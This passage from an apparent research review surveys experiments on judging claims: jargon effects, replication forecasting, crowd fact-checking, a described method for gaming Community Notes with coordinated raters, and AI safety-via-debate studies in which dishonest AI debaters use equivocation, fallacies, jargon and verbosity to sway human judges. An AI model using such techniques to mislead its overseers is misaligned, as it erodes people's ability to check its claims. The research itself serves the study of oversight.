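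Two simple exercises each reduced the advantage that jargon gave a circular explanation from about 1 point to about 0.5. In one, readers tried to answer a follow-up question that they could have answered only with the complete explanation. In the other, they tried to explain the phenomenon themselves. An opponent in a debate could ask the same kind of question, but these readers had to attempt the answer themselves, and a judge who only watches the exchange may not discover how little the explanation said.

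The effect may go beyond ratings. Väth and colleagues cite research by Silas and others in which scientifically irrelevant neuroscience affected people's intentions to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Silas and colleagues warned that people spreading misinformation could use technical language to make nonsense believable. Cruz and Lombrozo see a similar risk in AI systems, which may learn to include jargon because people like it.

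### Insiders reading their own field's prose

Armstrong's experiment comes closer to peer review, because the readers were professors judging writing in their own field. Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four published management papers with shorter sentences and simpler words, and also wrote harder versions of two of them. Thirty-two management professors at three American universities rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7, without knowing the authors or journals. More than 87% of the professors had refereed journal articles.

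| Topic of the paper | Easier version | Original | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail shopping | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Payment for answering mail surveys | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Marketing professional services | 3.5 | 3.6 | – |
| Decisions in queues | 2.9 | 4.6 | – |

Armstrong's conclusion that academics are impressed by less readable writing is broader than the ratings support. The professors marked down the easy versions, but the hard versions also scored slightly below the originals both times. More than half of the total drop for easy versions came from the paper on queues.

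The easy versions were much easier to read than any of the management journals Armstrong examined. The professors may have marked them down for not sounding like journal articles, which would mean that the usual style signals that a writer belongs to the field. They may also have thought that simple writing meant simple research, or the rewriting may have removed useful qualifications. Armstrong saw no change in content, but relied on personal judgement and does not report asking anyone else to check.

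Armstrong also compared how hard ten management journals were to read with their prestige, as rated by 20 academics. Harder journals tended to have more prestige, with a correlation of 0.67. But the list mixed research journals with magazines for managers. Without *Supervisory Management*, the easiest to read and the least prestigious, the correlation falls to about 0.48, which could be due to chance with only nine journals. Prestigious journals may also publish on harder subjects.

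Lawyers reached nearly the opposite verdict on legal writing. In *Even lawyers do not like legalese* (2023), Martínez, Mollica and Gibson gave lawyers contract extracts in two versions with the same meaning. One used rare words and put long definitions in the middle of sentences, and the other used simpler language. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports that lawyers remembered about 45% of the convoluted text and more than 50% of the simpler one. In an earlier study, non-lawyers remembered about 38% and 45 to 50%, respectively.

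A second group of more than 100 lawyers rated the simpler contracts as better written and just as enforceable, and were more willing to hire the person who wrote them. If lawyers used legalese to recognise one another, they should have preferred to hire the person who wrote it. Martínez and colleagues concluded that lawyers still write this way mostly because they copy old contracts. A convention can therefore persist even when the people who use it would prefer something else, so the amount of jargon in a field is poor evidence of what its judges reward.

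Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, objects that the legalese was a caricature. In Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, he searched two months of contracts filed with the US financial regulator for words in the published example. "Scienter" appeared in 13 contracts and "inter se" in 21, compared with 3,742 for "negligence". He thinks the supposedly simple version was closer to ordinary legalese. If so, the lawyers may have preferred it because it sounded more like what their colleagues write, as the membership explanation would predict. Adams examined only the pair of extracts printed in the article, but he had nothing to gain from defending legalese, since he makes his living teaching lawyers to write more clearly.

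His other objection, about precision, is that the example left out phrases such as "indemnify and hold harmless", which many lawyers believe have a particular legal effect. Adams thinks such phrases cause disputes, but lawyers might have refused to give them up. Evidence that lawyers can do without "hereinbefore" therefore doesn't extend to technical terms.

*Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (2024), by the same team, found that non-lawyers also write convoluted sentences when asked to write a law. According to MIT News, about 200 people wrote laws against crimes such as burglary and arson, and stories about the same crimes. Gibson compares the style to the old-fashioned rhymes people put in magic spells. It seems to signal authority to everyone, and anyone can copy it, so it would be a poor test of who belongs to the profession.

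Baldwin complained that insiders judging debates rewarded bad arguments made in the insiders' own style. None of these experiments tests that directly. The neuroscientists read vocabulary from their own field, but it was plainly irrelevant where it appeared. The professors and lawyers read their own field's prose, but nobody knew which of the management papers were sound, and the contracts did not argue for anything. A direct test would give specialists sound and faulty arguments from their own field, each written in both the usual style and plain words, and count how often they accepted the faulty ones. It would also measure whether relevant technical terms helped them find the fault, which is the main benefit expected under the precision explanation. The test should also include an opponent, as a 2026 AI debate experiment with a jargon condition did, because a specialist who misses an empty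 phrase when reading alone may notice it once somebody asks what it means.

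## Tests with known answers: lay crowds against specialists

Peer reviewers rarely learn whether a paper they accepted was right. But when researchers repeat a published experiment with new participants, they can use the result to score anyone who tried to predict it. The result is an imperfect measure of the truth, since a replication of a true finding can fail by chance, but it doesn't depend on the forecasters' opinions.

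### Predicting which studies will replicate

Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked people without a doctorate in psychology or a professional background in social science to predict the results of 27 replications. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, each person read a short account of a study's hypothesis, method and main finding, then said whether the study would replicate. Some also saw a Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly the original data supported the hypothesis, with a label such as "moderate evidence".

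Researchers had made forecasts for the same two replication projects. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled these with forecasts from two other projects. The forecasters first answered a survey and then traded in a prediction market, where a contract paid out only if the study replicated. The final price serves as the group's estimate of the probability of replication.

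Marcoci and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, asked novices and more experienced people to judge whether claims from early social research on the pandemic would replicate. The novices were 88 undergraduates. The experienced group had 98 members, mostly graduate students, with some established researchers. Twenty-nine of the claims later had a sufficiently large replication.

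The last column of the table gives the score of someone who predicted success every time.

| Forecasters | Findings | Correct | Always predicting success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, description only | 27 | 59% | 52% |
| Laypeople, description and strength of evidence | 27 | 67% | 52% |
| Researchers, average survey answer | 45 | 76% | 53% |
| Researchers, market price | 45 | 80% | 53% |
| Undergraduates, COVID-19 claims | 29 | 69% | 66% |
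| Experienced group, COVID-19 claims | 29 | 61% | 66% |

The gap between the researchers and the laypeople looks large, partly because their forecasts were scored differently. The researchers' 45 findings come from the same projects as the laypeople's 27, but the lay figures are averages of individual scores, while the researchers' figures are scores for the pooled forecast of a whole group. Pooling removes many individual errors, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. The researchers also had links to the original papers and the plans for each replication.

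*Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) points out that lay forecasts of this sort relied on experts to turn each study into a short, accessible description. Hoogeveen and colleagues therefore tested whether laypeople can judge a claim after an expert has explained it, which is easier than judging a scientific paper.

Marcoci and colleagues predicted that the experienced group would do better when both groups had the same materials, but it did not. They note that the experienced group knew research methods but not the subjects of the claims, which included humour in Italy during lockdown. So the result is evidence about general research training, not subject expertise. Neither group did much better than a person who always predicted success, and the experienced group did slightly worse.

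A separate team ran a survey and a market on the same COVID-19 claims. Marcoci and colleagues report that the average survey answer was right 72% of the time and the final market price 69%. Forecasts based only on the original study's *p*-value, a standard measure of how easily chance could produce a result, were right 76% of the time. With 29 findings, the gap between 69% and 76% is two findings. Still, the laypeople in the 2020 study also improved when they saw a single number about the strength of the evidence, so much of a specialist's advantage here may come from knowing which number to look at.

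Laypeople and researchers were also both too optimistic about how many findings would replicate. Of the 103 findings that Gordon and colleagues pooled, researchers expected just over 60% to replicate, and 49% did. Forecasts were also too high for the 28 well-known psychology experiments in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026). The market forecast was 70% and the survey forecast was 65%, but 57% replicated.

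The most recent large test gave similar results. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (2026), by Mody and colleagues, compared prediction markets with discussion groups on 37 replications. The markets were typically right 73% of the time and the groups 68%. In the first round of a public contest for automated forecasting, no team's system beat the score for answering "50%" every time, but in the second round the best model from each of 15 teams did, according to the Center for Open Science's *predicting replicability challenge round 3 results*.

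### Does discussion make a crowd wiser?

Forecasters in the COVID-19 study gave a private estimate, with a range to show how uncertain they were. They then read their group's estimates and reasons, discussed the claim and privately revised their answers. The undergraduates and the experienced group started with ranges of similar width. After discussion, the undergraduates' ranges were about three percentage points narrower than the experienced group's, and the undergraduates had changed their estimates more.

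Their accuracy had improved too little to justify the extra confidence. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is the score for always answering "50%", the undergraduates went from 0.56 to 0.58 and the experienced group stayed at 0.57. But discussion helped the undergraduates move more of their estimates to the correct side of 50%.

*How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz and colleagues, 2011) reports a clearer case of a crowd's answers converging without improving. Students answered factual questions several times, and some could see others' estimates. Those students' answers moved closer together and their confidence rose, but the crowd's average did not become more accurate.

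In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, Navajas and colleagues (2018) found that discussion can make a crowd's estimates much more accurate. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average answer from just four groups, 20 people in total, was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

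The results may differ because the students in the 2011 experiment saw only numbers, while the groups of five could explain their reasoning. The students could copy an estimate but not find out why it was wrong. The groups also worked separately, so a confident person with a bad argument could mislead at most four others. A court that seats all its jurors in one room lacks that protection. The conditions also suited discussion, since people can combine scraps of knowledge about a tower's height and nobody in the audience stood to gain from a wrong answer.

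### Small crowds and professional fact-checkers

News stories are closer to the disputes that judges face, because readers often want one side to be right. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), 1,128 Americans recruited online rated articles that Facebook's software had flagged for possible fact-checking. Each person saw the headline and opening of 20 articles, and half also saw each article's publisher. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles, spending up to 30 minutes on each, while the laypeople spent an average of 36 seconds per article.

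The three fact-checkers often disagreed. They all chose the same label (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for 49% of articles, and three different labels for 9%. Their accuracy ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.62, which fell to 0.56 for political news.

Allen and colleagues built politically balanced lay groups, with equal weight for Democrats and Republicans, and compared their average rating with the fact-checkers' average.

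| Lay group | Correlation with the fact-checkers' average |
|---|---|
| 8 people who saw the publisher | 0.58 |
| 12 people who did not | 0.57 |
| 22 people who saw the publisher | 0.66 |

The first two figures are not significantly below 0.62, so Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match professionals. The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's ratings. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the others as well as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. Even so, the crowd came close with much less work, and ten ratings cost about 90 cents at the study's rates.

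The crowd did best when the fact-checkers were unanimous. Shown one true article and one that was not true, a crowd of 26 laypeople rated the true one higher at least 90% of the time in those cases, and 74 to 78% of the time when the fact-checkers disagreed. Individual laypeople still made many mistakes. Using only people with more political knowledge, or only those who scored well on a reasoning test, did not significantly improve the results of a group of 26. It did roughly halve the number of people needed for the crowd to agree with the fact-checkers as closely as they agreed with one another.

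Fact-checkers' judgments are a weaker ground truth than a replication, because any mistake the fact-checkers share is counted as correct. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did. They may have judged news better or shared the fact-checkers' politics, and the ratings don't show which.

### How Community Notes filters partisan votes

The social network X lets volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts through a system called Community Notes. Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems. One volunteer writes a note and others rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, because a simple majority would let the larger political camp publish any note it liked.

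*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the core calculation. The algorithm models each rating as

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

Here *μ* is the average rating across the system, and *i*(rater) adjusts for how generous or harsh the rater is. The two *f* terms place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which in practice usually runs from left to right. The algorithm estimates these positions from past ratings, without any data on people's politics. If the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of the *f* terms is positive and accounts for some of the rater's approval. The remaining term, *i*(note), is the note's helpfulness after allowing for partisanship. X normally shows a note only if this score exceeds 0.40.

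For a single note, the calculation is like drawing a line through a graph with raters' viewpoints along the bottom and their ratings up the side. The note's score depends on the height of the line at the centre. Suppose 90 raters on the left all call a note helpful and 10 on the right, equally far from the centre, all call it unhelpful. The average rating is 0.90, but the line crosses the centre at 0.50, as it would if the camps were equal in size. If 80% of each camp calls the note helpful, the line is flat at 0.80. (The real algorithm also subtracts the usual generosity of raters and shrinks extreme estimates.)

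This removes errors that only one camp makes, but not errors that both make. If people on the left and right both approve of a note because it sounds official, the algorithm will count that as agreement. A true note that one camp refuses to accept will probably stay hidden.

### Slow verdicts and organised raters

Most notes never get a verdict. Of the 1.85 million notes in the data that Selvam and colleagues used, which ran to January 2025, 88.1% still needed more ratings, 7.9% had reached "helpful" status and 4.0% were "not helpful". Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, cite an average delay of 26 hours before a note appears, by which time most people who will see the post have already seen it. They also cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it.

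Coverage remained poor during the 2026 US midterm elections. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false election claims on X (*X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, The Straits Times, 2026). Meta had by then replaced its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system. Its notes caught politicians but were not always fact-checks (Mantzarlis, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, 2026). Failing to flag a false claim is different from judging a claim wrongly, and earlier studies that Truong and colleagues cite found that volunteers could be about as accurate as professionals.

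Truong and colleagues measured errors in the system itself by running X's public code on simulated ratings. They invented 20,000 notes of known quality and 10,750 raters. Even with honest raters, the algorithm left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in every scenario of this size. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful. Raters who deliberately marked down good notes did more damage. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, the algorithm published no helpful notes, because they had shifted the consensus it uses to identify unreliable raters. The researchers chose the rules these raters followed, so the threshold on the real platform may be different.

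Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, studied how organised raters could get a bad note published. The raters first build false histories, with some accounts rating old notes as a left-wing user would and others as a right-wing user would, until the algorithm places them on opposite sides. Then all of them rate the target note as helpful, and the algorithm treats their ratings as agreement between opposing sides.

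In an offline test on real ratings, fewer than ten extra votes could get up to 10.7% of notes with below-average scores published. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could be published this way. Ten accounts would cost about $30 for a month's phone service, plus 50 cents' worth of time. The test covered only the core algorithm, and X has other safeguards that look for accounts that repeatedly vote together.

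The team's remedy was to stop attackers from choosing which notes to judge. X now also calculates a score from the ratings it has requested from volunteers, and withholds a note if this score differs too much from the one based on everyone's ratings. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. Conferences that assign papers partly at random use the same defence against collusion rings. Allen and colleagues had warned in 2021 that crowds who choose what to rate could be more vulnerable to coordinated attacks than crowds who receive articles at random.

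### Crowds that nobody was trying to persuade

Few of the crowds with good scores faced a skilled advocate. The replication forecasters read neutral summaries, and no one tried to persuade the people estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower of a wrong answer. The news articles in the 2021 study may have been written to mislead, but their writers could not study the raters or adjust a headline after seeing the votes. These results therefore show how often crowds are right about questions as they arise. They don't show how crowds would do if an advocate picked the questions they get wrong, such as whether a surprising experiment will replicate when laypeople and researchers both wrongly expect it to.

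Community Notes is the main exception, because its writers can see which notes succeed and write more like them. Some of those writers are now AI systems. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) reports that six AI note writers run by X dominate the system, while raters with differing views still decide which notes appear. A very large pool of lay judges is therefore overseeing AI systems. We can't tell from the raters' approval whether these systems are getting better at correcting posts or only at writing notes that raters on both sides like. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of the published notes against evidence the raters had not supplied.

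## Experiments with people judging AI debates

In experiments on AI debate, unlike most tests of lay forecasters and news raters, a skilled debater argues for the wrong answer.

### Debates between people

Before AI systems could argue well, people played the debaters. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe trying this at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 with questions from a book of physics puzzles. One asks what happens to the water level in a glass when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

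The researchers first recruited judges on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, but these judges tended to rush. The researchers then switched to stronger judges and let them question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. This is an informal observation without figures, and the quality of the judges changed at the same time as the rules on questions. But it suggests that better judges are not enough if the rules let a dishonest debater avoid the point.

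Dishonest debaters could defend a flawed argument by using words with two meanings. Suppose a debater argues that when the air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, "the iceberg" sinks and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does displace more water, but the total displacement need not rise. If it means the ice and the trapped air together, a rise in displacement would make the tub overflow, but displacement doesn't rise. The debater can use whichever meaning protects the step under attack. The honest debater then has 250 characters to explain the switch to a judge who may never have thought about displacement.

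Barnes and colleagues proposed cross-examination as a remedy. Because developers can copy an AI system, a debater could question copies of its opponent saved before the opponent knew which step would be challenged. If the copies always say "the ice alone", the honest debater knows which step to challenge. If they give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. In the mathematical model of debate, cross-examination extends the problems debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which is probably a larger class.

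They had no such remedy for flaws that nobody could find. Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was fairly sure the dishonest argument was wrong, because its conclusion seemed to allow a perpetual motion machine, but she could not find the mistaken step. Under the rules, an argument stands if the opponent cannot show what is wrong with it. A physicist judging the debate might have rejected the conclusion anyway, but debate is supposed to work for judges who lack that knowledge.

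Later experiments used questions about stories that the judges had not read. In two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues, debates of only one or two turns did not make people more accurate, according to Carro and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

Longer debates worked better for Michael and colleagues, whose judges were mostly competitive student debaters. They chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. Judges stated how likely they thought each answer was and could pay a small penalty to hear another round:

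judge's score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. After two extra rounds, a judge who gave the right answer a 90% chance scored −0.25, while one who gave it a 10% chance scored −3.42. Judges competed for the best average score, so they had a strong reason not to overstate their confidence.

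In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing sides. In consultancy, 52% of mistakes happened because the adviser hid the relevant evidence. More skilled speakers should therefore make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable.

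These judges had debating experience, and they learned the right answer after every session. They had also been judging debates for months before Michael and colleagues added consultancy in June 2023, so practice may account for some of the ten-point gap. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy.

### Stronger AI debaters and trained recruits

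Khan and colleagues made AI debaters more persuasive and found that debate clearly helped human judges. The debating model, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and an AI system picked the one it rated most likely to convince a judge. The questions came from the same collection Michael and colleagues had used. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

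These judges had passed a selection test and then practised for five weeks before the final round of 953 judgements, so they were not a random sample of the public.

Judges who could ask questions were right as often as those who only read a finished transcript, perhaps because the debaters had already raised the points that mattered. Judges most often reached a wrong verdict because the debater with the right answer made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations. Verdicts were more likely to be right when the judges were confident. If the researchers kept only the transcript verdicts in which a judge was at least 75% sure, they lost about a third of the questions, but the remaining verdicts were right 94% of the time.

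Khan and colleagues also used AI judges to test how the speakers' persuasiveness affects the accuracy of verdicts. Verdicts became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when advisers were. Persuasiveness helped both debaters, but it helped the one with the right answer more. This is some of the best evidence for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

But software marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, and judges knew to trust only those. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this tool, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story. Many disputes about policy or research plans have no text that would let a judge check the evidence so easily.

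### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people who held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims from a set of 121, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks.

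Judges first said whether they thought a claim was true. They then took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and answered again. The speakers could cite reference sources, and judges could ask questions. The experiment included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Correct answers | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
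|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues also report an advantage of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures compare debate with consultancy, in which judges listen to a single adviser. The figure for mainstream judges is larger because they became less accurate after consultancy. The figure for sceptics could be due to chance.

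When mainstream judges started with a right answer and the adviser argued against it, they kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. People who trust scientific authority may also trust an adviser who cites studies, though the experiment did not test this. Holding the mainstream view gave these judges almost no advantage on the detailed claims before they heard any arguments.

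Judges were also overconfident, though less so after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

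The team then gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants and asked it to judge in their place. With these profiles, GPT-4o was right after debates 78.5% of the time when the debaters also knew the judge's profile, and 77.3% when they did not. The human participants were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without any profile was right 69.8% of the time.

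The profiles did not make GPT-4o better at predicting what a particular person would decide. After debates, it agreed with the human verdict 66% of the time with a profile and 68% without one. Two judges with accuracies of 70.1% and 78.5% would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were independent. The profiles improved GPT-4o's verdicts, but not by making it closely imitate the people described, so the result does not show that imitation sceptics judge better than real ones.

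### The same detective case in a different style

In the COVID-19 debates, the AI debaters mostly presented conflicting evidence and rarely told stories or tried to build rapport. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a debater deliberately appeals to a judge's habits.

The debates used four detective stories with known solutions, about a missing quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a trophy. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story most often blamed. Each side first described the facts, then made its case and finally answered the other side. Neither could invent evidence.

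Each story had one untouched debate. The researchers also rewrote one side's case and rebuttal using one of four techniques:

- *anchoring*, which here meant organising the later speeches around facts from the opening
- *verbosity*, or making the same case at greater length
- *fallacies*, such as distorting the other side's position or treating two explanations as the only ones possible
- *jargon*, in the form of legal or forensic language that added no information

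The researchers applied each technique to each side in two versions, which makes 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Half of the rewritten speeches argued that the culprit was guilty and half argued that the innocent suspect was, so they could separate the effect of a technique from the effect of being right.

The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and kept 369 after excluding those who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast. Each person judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus by naming the culprit.

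The first speaker won 66.9% of debates when it used a technique and 49.7% when its opponent did. On average, the win rate shifted by half of this gap, 8.6 percentage points, towards the side using a technique.

| Technique | Judges | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
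| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four | 297 | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined result is unlikely to be due to chance, but any of the four separate results could be. The experiment therefore does not establish that jargon wins debates or show which techniques work better than others. An effect of the size seen here for jargon would matter if it were real.

The figure of 8.6 points comes from rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI model, so it is not the average effect of using jargon or making a longer speech. Before recruiting anyone, Liu and colleagues showed every debate to six AI models. They kept a rewritten debate only if at least one model switched to the side using the technique and none switched away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. This selection makes sense in a test of vulnerability, because a calculating debater might do the same.

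Two other features make the result harder to interpret. The verbose versions added a supporting reason, so some judges may have responded to that reason rather than to the length. The opponent's speeches were also identical in the plain and rewritten debates, so the opponent could answer the underlying claims but could not ask what jargon meant or point out a fallacy. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, trying to answer a follow-up question halved the advantage that jargon gave an empty explanation. An opponent that could respond to the rewritten speeches might have reduced the shift in the same way.

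The first speaker won 70.8% of the untouched debates, slightly more than when it used a technique. On these figures, the techniques helped only the second speaker, but this may be chance, because the comparison included only 72 judges and four transcripts. The evidence that it matters which side uses a technique is stronger than the evidence that both sides gain from one.

Judges were poor at noticing that a debate had been rewritten. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a rewritten debate said they had noticed some bias in it, compared with 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30% could say which side had used a technique, and 11% could identify the technique.

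Judges who correctly identified the side using a technique had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Spotting the technique may have helped them resist it. But they identified the side after choosing a winner, and people may be quicker to see bias in a speaker they have just rejected. The judges who identified the correct side were no better than the others at finding the culprit.

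### Experience and the first speaker

Liu and colleagues also asked the judges about their experience judging and taking part in debates, and how familiar they were with detective stories and with the technique they had just read. None of these consistently protected judges from the techniques or made them more accurate. Judges who said they knew detective stories well found the culprit 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who said they did not.

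This is useful evidence against the idea that a little experience is enough. It is weaker evidence about experienced insiders, because the participants came from a general online pool and rated their own experience. Someone who judged a few school debates may call that considerable experience. The measure also covers only experience in debating, while the reviewers and neuroscientists in other experiments had years of subject expertise.

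The study reports a large advantage for the first speaker. Judges found the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, that side always spoke first in the stories about the quarterback and the necklace, and always second in the other two. If the clues in the first pair were easier to follow, the same gap would appear without any preference for the first speaker. By contrast, Barnes and McPartlon's judges, both lay and experienced, tended to favour the opposition team that spoke last.

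In the necklace story, a judge's verdict could depend on which clue they relied on. The culprit's pointed heels had left marks in a thick carpet, while the innocent suspect, a retired colonel, wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence, 29 were right. Of the 16 who gave another main reason, only 4 were right, and many of the 16 thought the colonel's pockets had given him an opportunity to hide the necklace.

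Directing judges to physical evidence might therefore help, but nobody has tested this. It would not have been enough by itself, because across the stories, judges who relied on physical evidence still voted for the side using a technique 69% of the time.

### One debate each, on unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people and found a more encouraging result. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, lab-grown embryo models and images of black holes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater made three statements of up to 100 words.

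The researchers first asked each participant a general question, such as whether anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. This let them recruit people with true and false beliefs in roughly equal numbers. Participants then chose between two specific statements. The first was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, holding back an existing market. The second was that the government had paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because the idea was not viable. Participants chose again after a debate about the two statements.

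| Correct answers | Before | After | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The debate group in the second row improved by 16 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Of its 92 members, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 changed the other way. Most of the gain came from people with a false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. People with a true general belief improved from 62% to 70%.

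But this group had started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its score would probably have risen even if people had changed their answers at random. If people with right and wrong answers had been equally likely to change them, about 13 or 14 of the 23 changes would have been towards the right answer. In fact 19 were, so the low start seems to explain only part of the gain.

The groups in the last two rows read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48% to 59% after the debate. This gain of about ten points is probably a better guide than the 16-point gain, and it is close to the seven points that Rahman and colleagues found on a more contentious subject.

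In consultancy, where the adviser had no opponent, people's accuracy fell slightly while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100. The debate and consultancy groups ended nine points apart, which could be chance in groups of this size, so comparing each group with its own starting point is more informative.

Another group of people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. The debate may have taught them something general about the topic, such as supersonic flight, but the experiment was too small to tell.

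### Votes, discussion and confidence

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge debates better than individuals. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) afterwards. Giving more weight to confident votes raised the number after the debate by only two groups, to 65.3%, which was the highest overall score for human judges in the study.

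The gain from voting is about what Condorcet's theorem predicts. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time would reach the right majority verdict 63% of the time. The judges in the experiment never met and had only a short text in common, so their errors may have been fairly independent.

Discussing the debate with each other did not help people judge it. Groups of two to four talked online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and six people changed to the right answer while seven changed to the wrong one. People who have all just read the same debate about an unfamiliar subject have less to tell one another than the people in Navajas and colleagues' experiment, who could pool what each of them knew.

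In this study, 74% of people who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right, compared with 61% of everyone in the same analysis. By contrast, the most confident judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment found the culprit less than half the time. In the debates that used a technique, more confident judges were also slightly more likely to vote for the side using it. Weighting votes by confidence may therefore work well when debaters argue plainly, but badly when one of them uses a style that makes judges confident.

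### Panels of copies and panels of different models

Debate helped the AI judges in the same study much less reliably. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so a debate could add little to their knowledge but could still mislead them.

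To study disagreement, the researchers instructed some AI judges to start from the true general belief and others from the false one. They then formed panels of three or seven judges, in which either the true or the false belief had a majority of one. Some panels used only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. For others, the researchers mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and gave each judge a different personal background.

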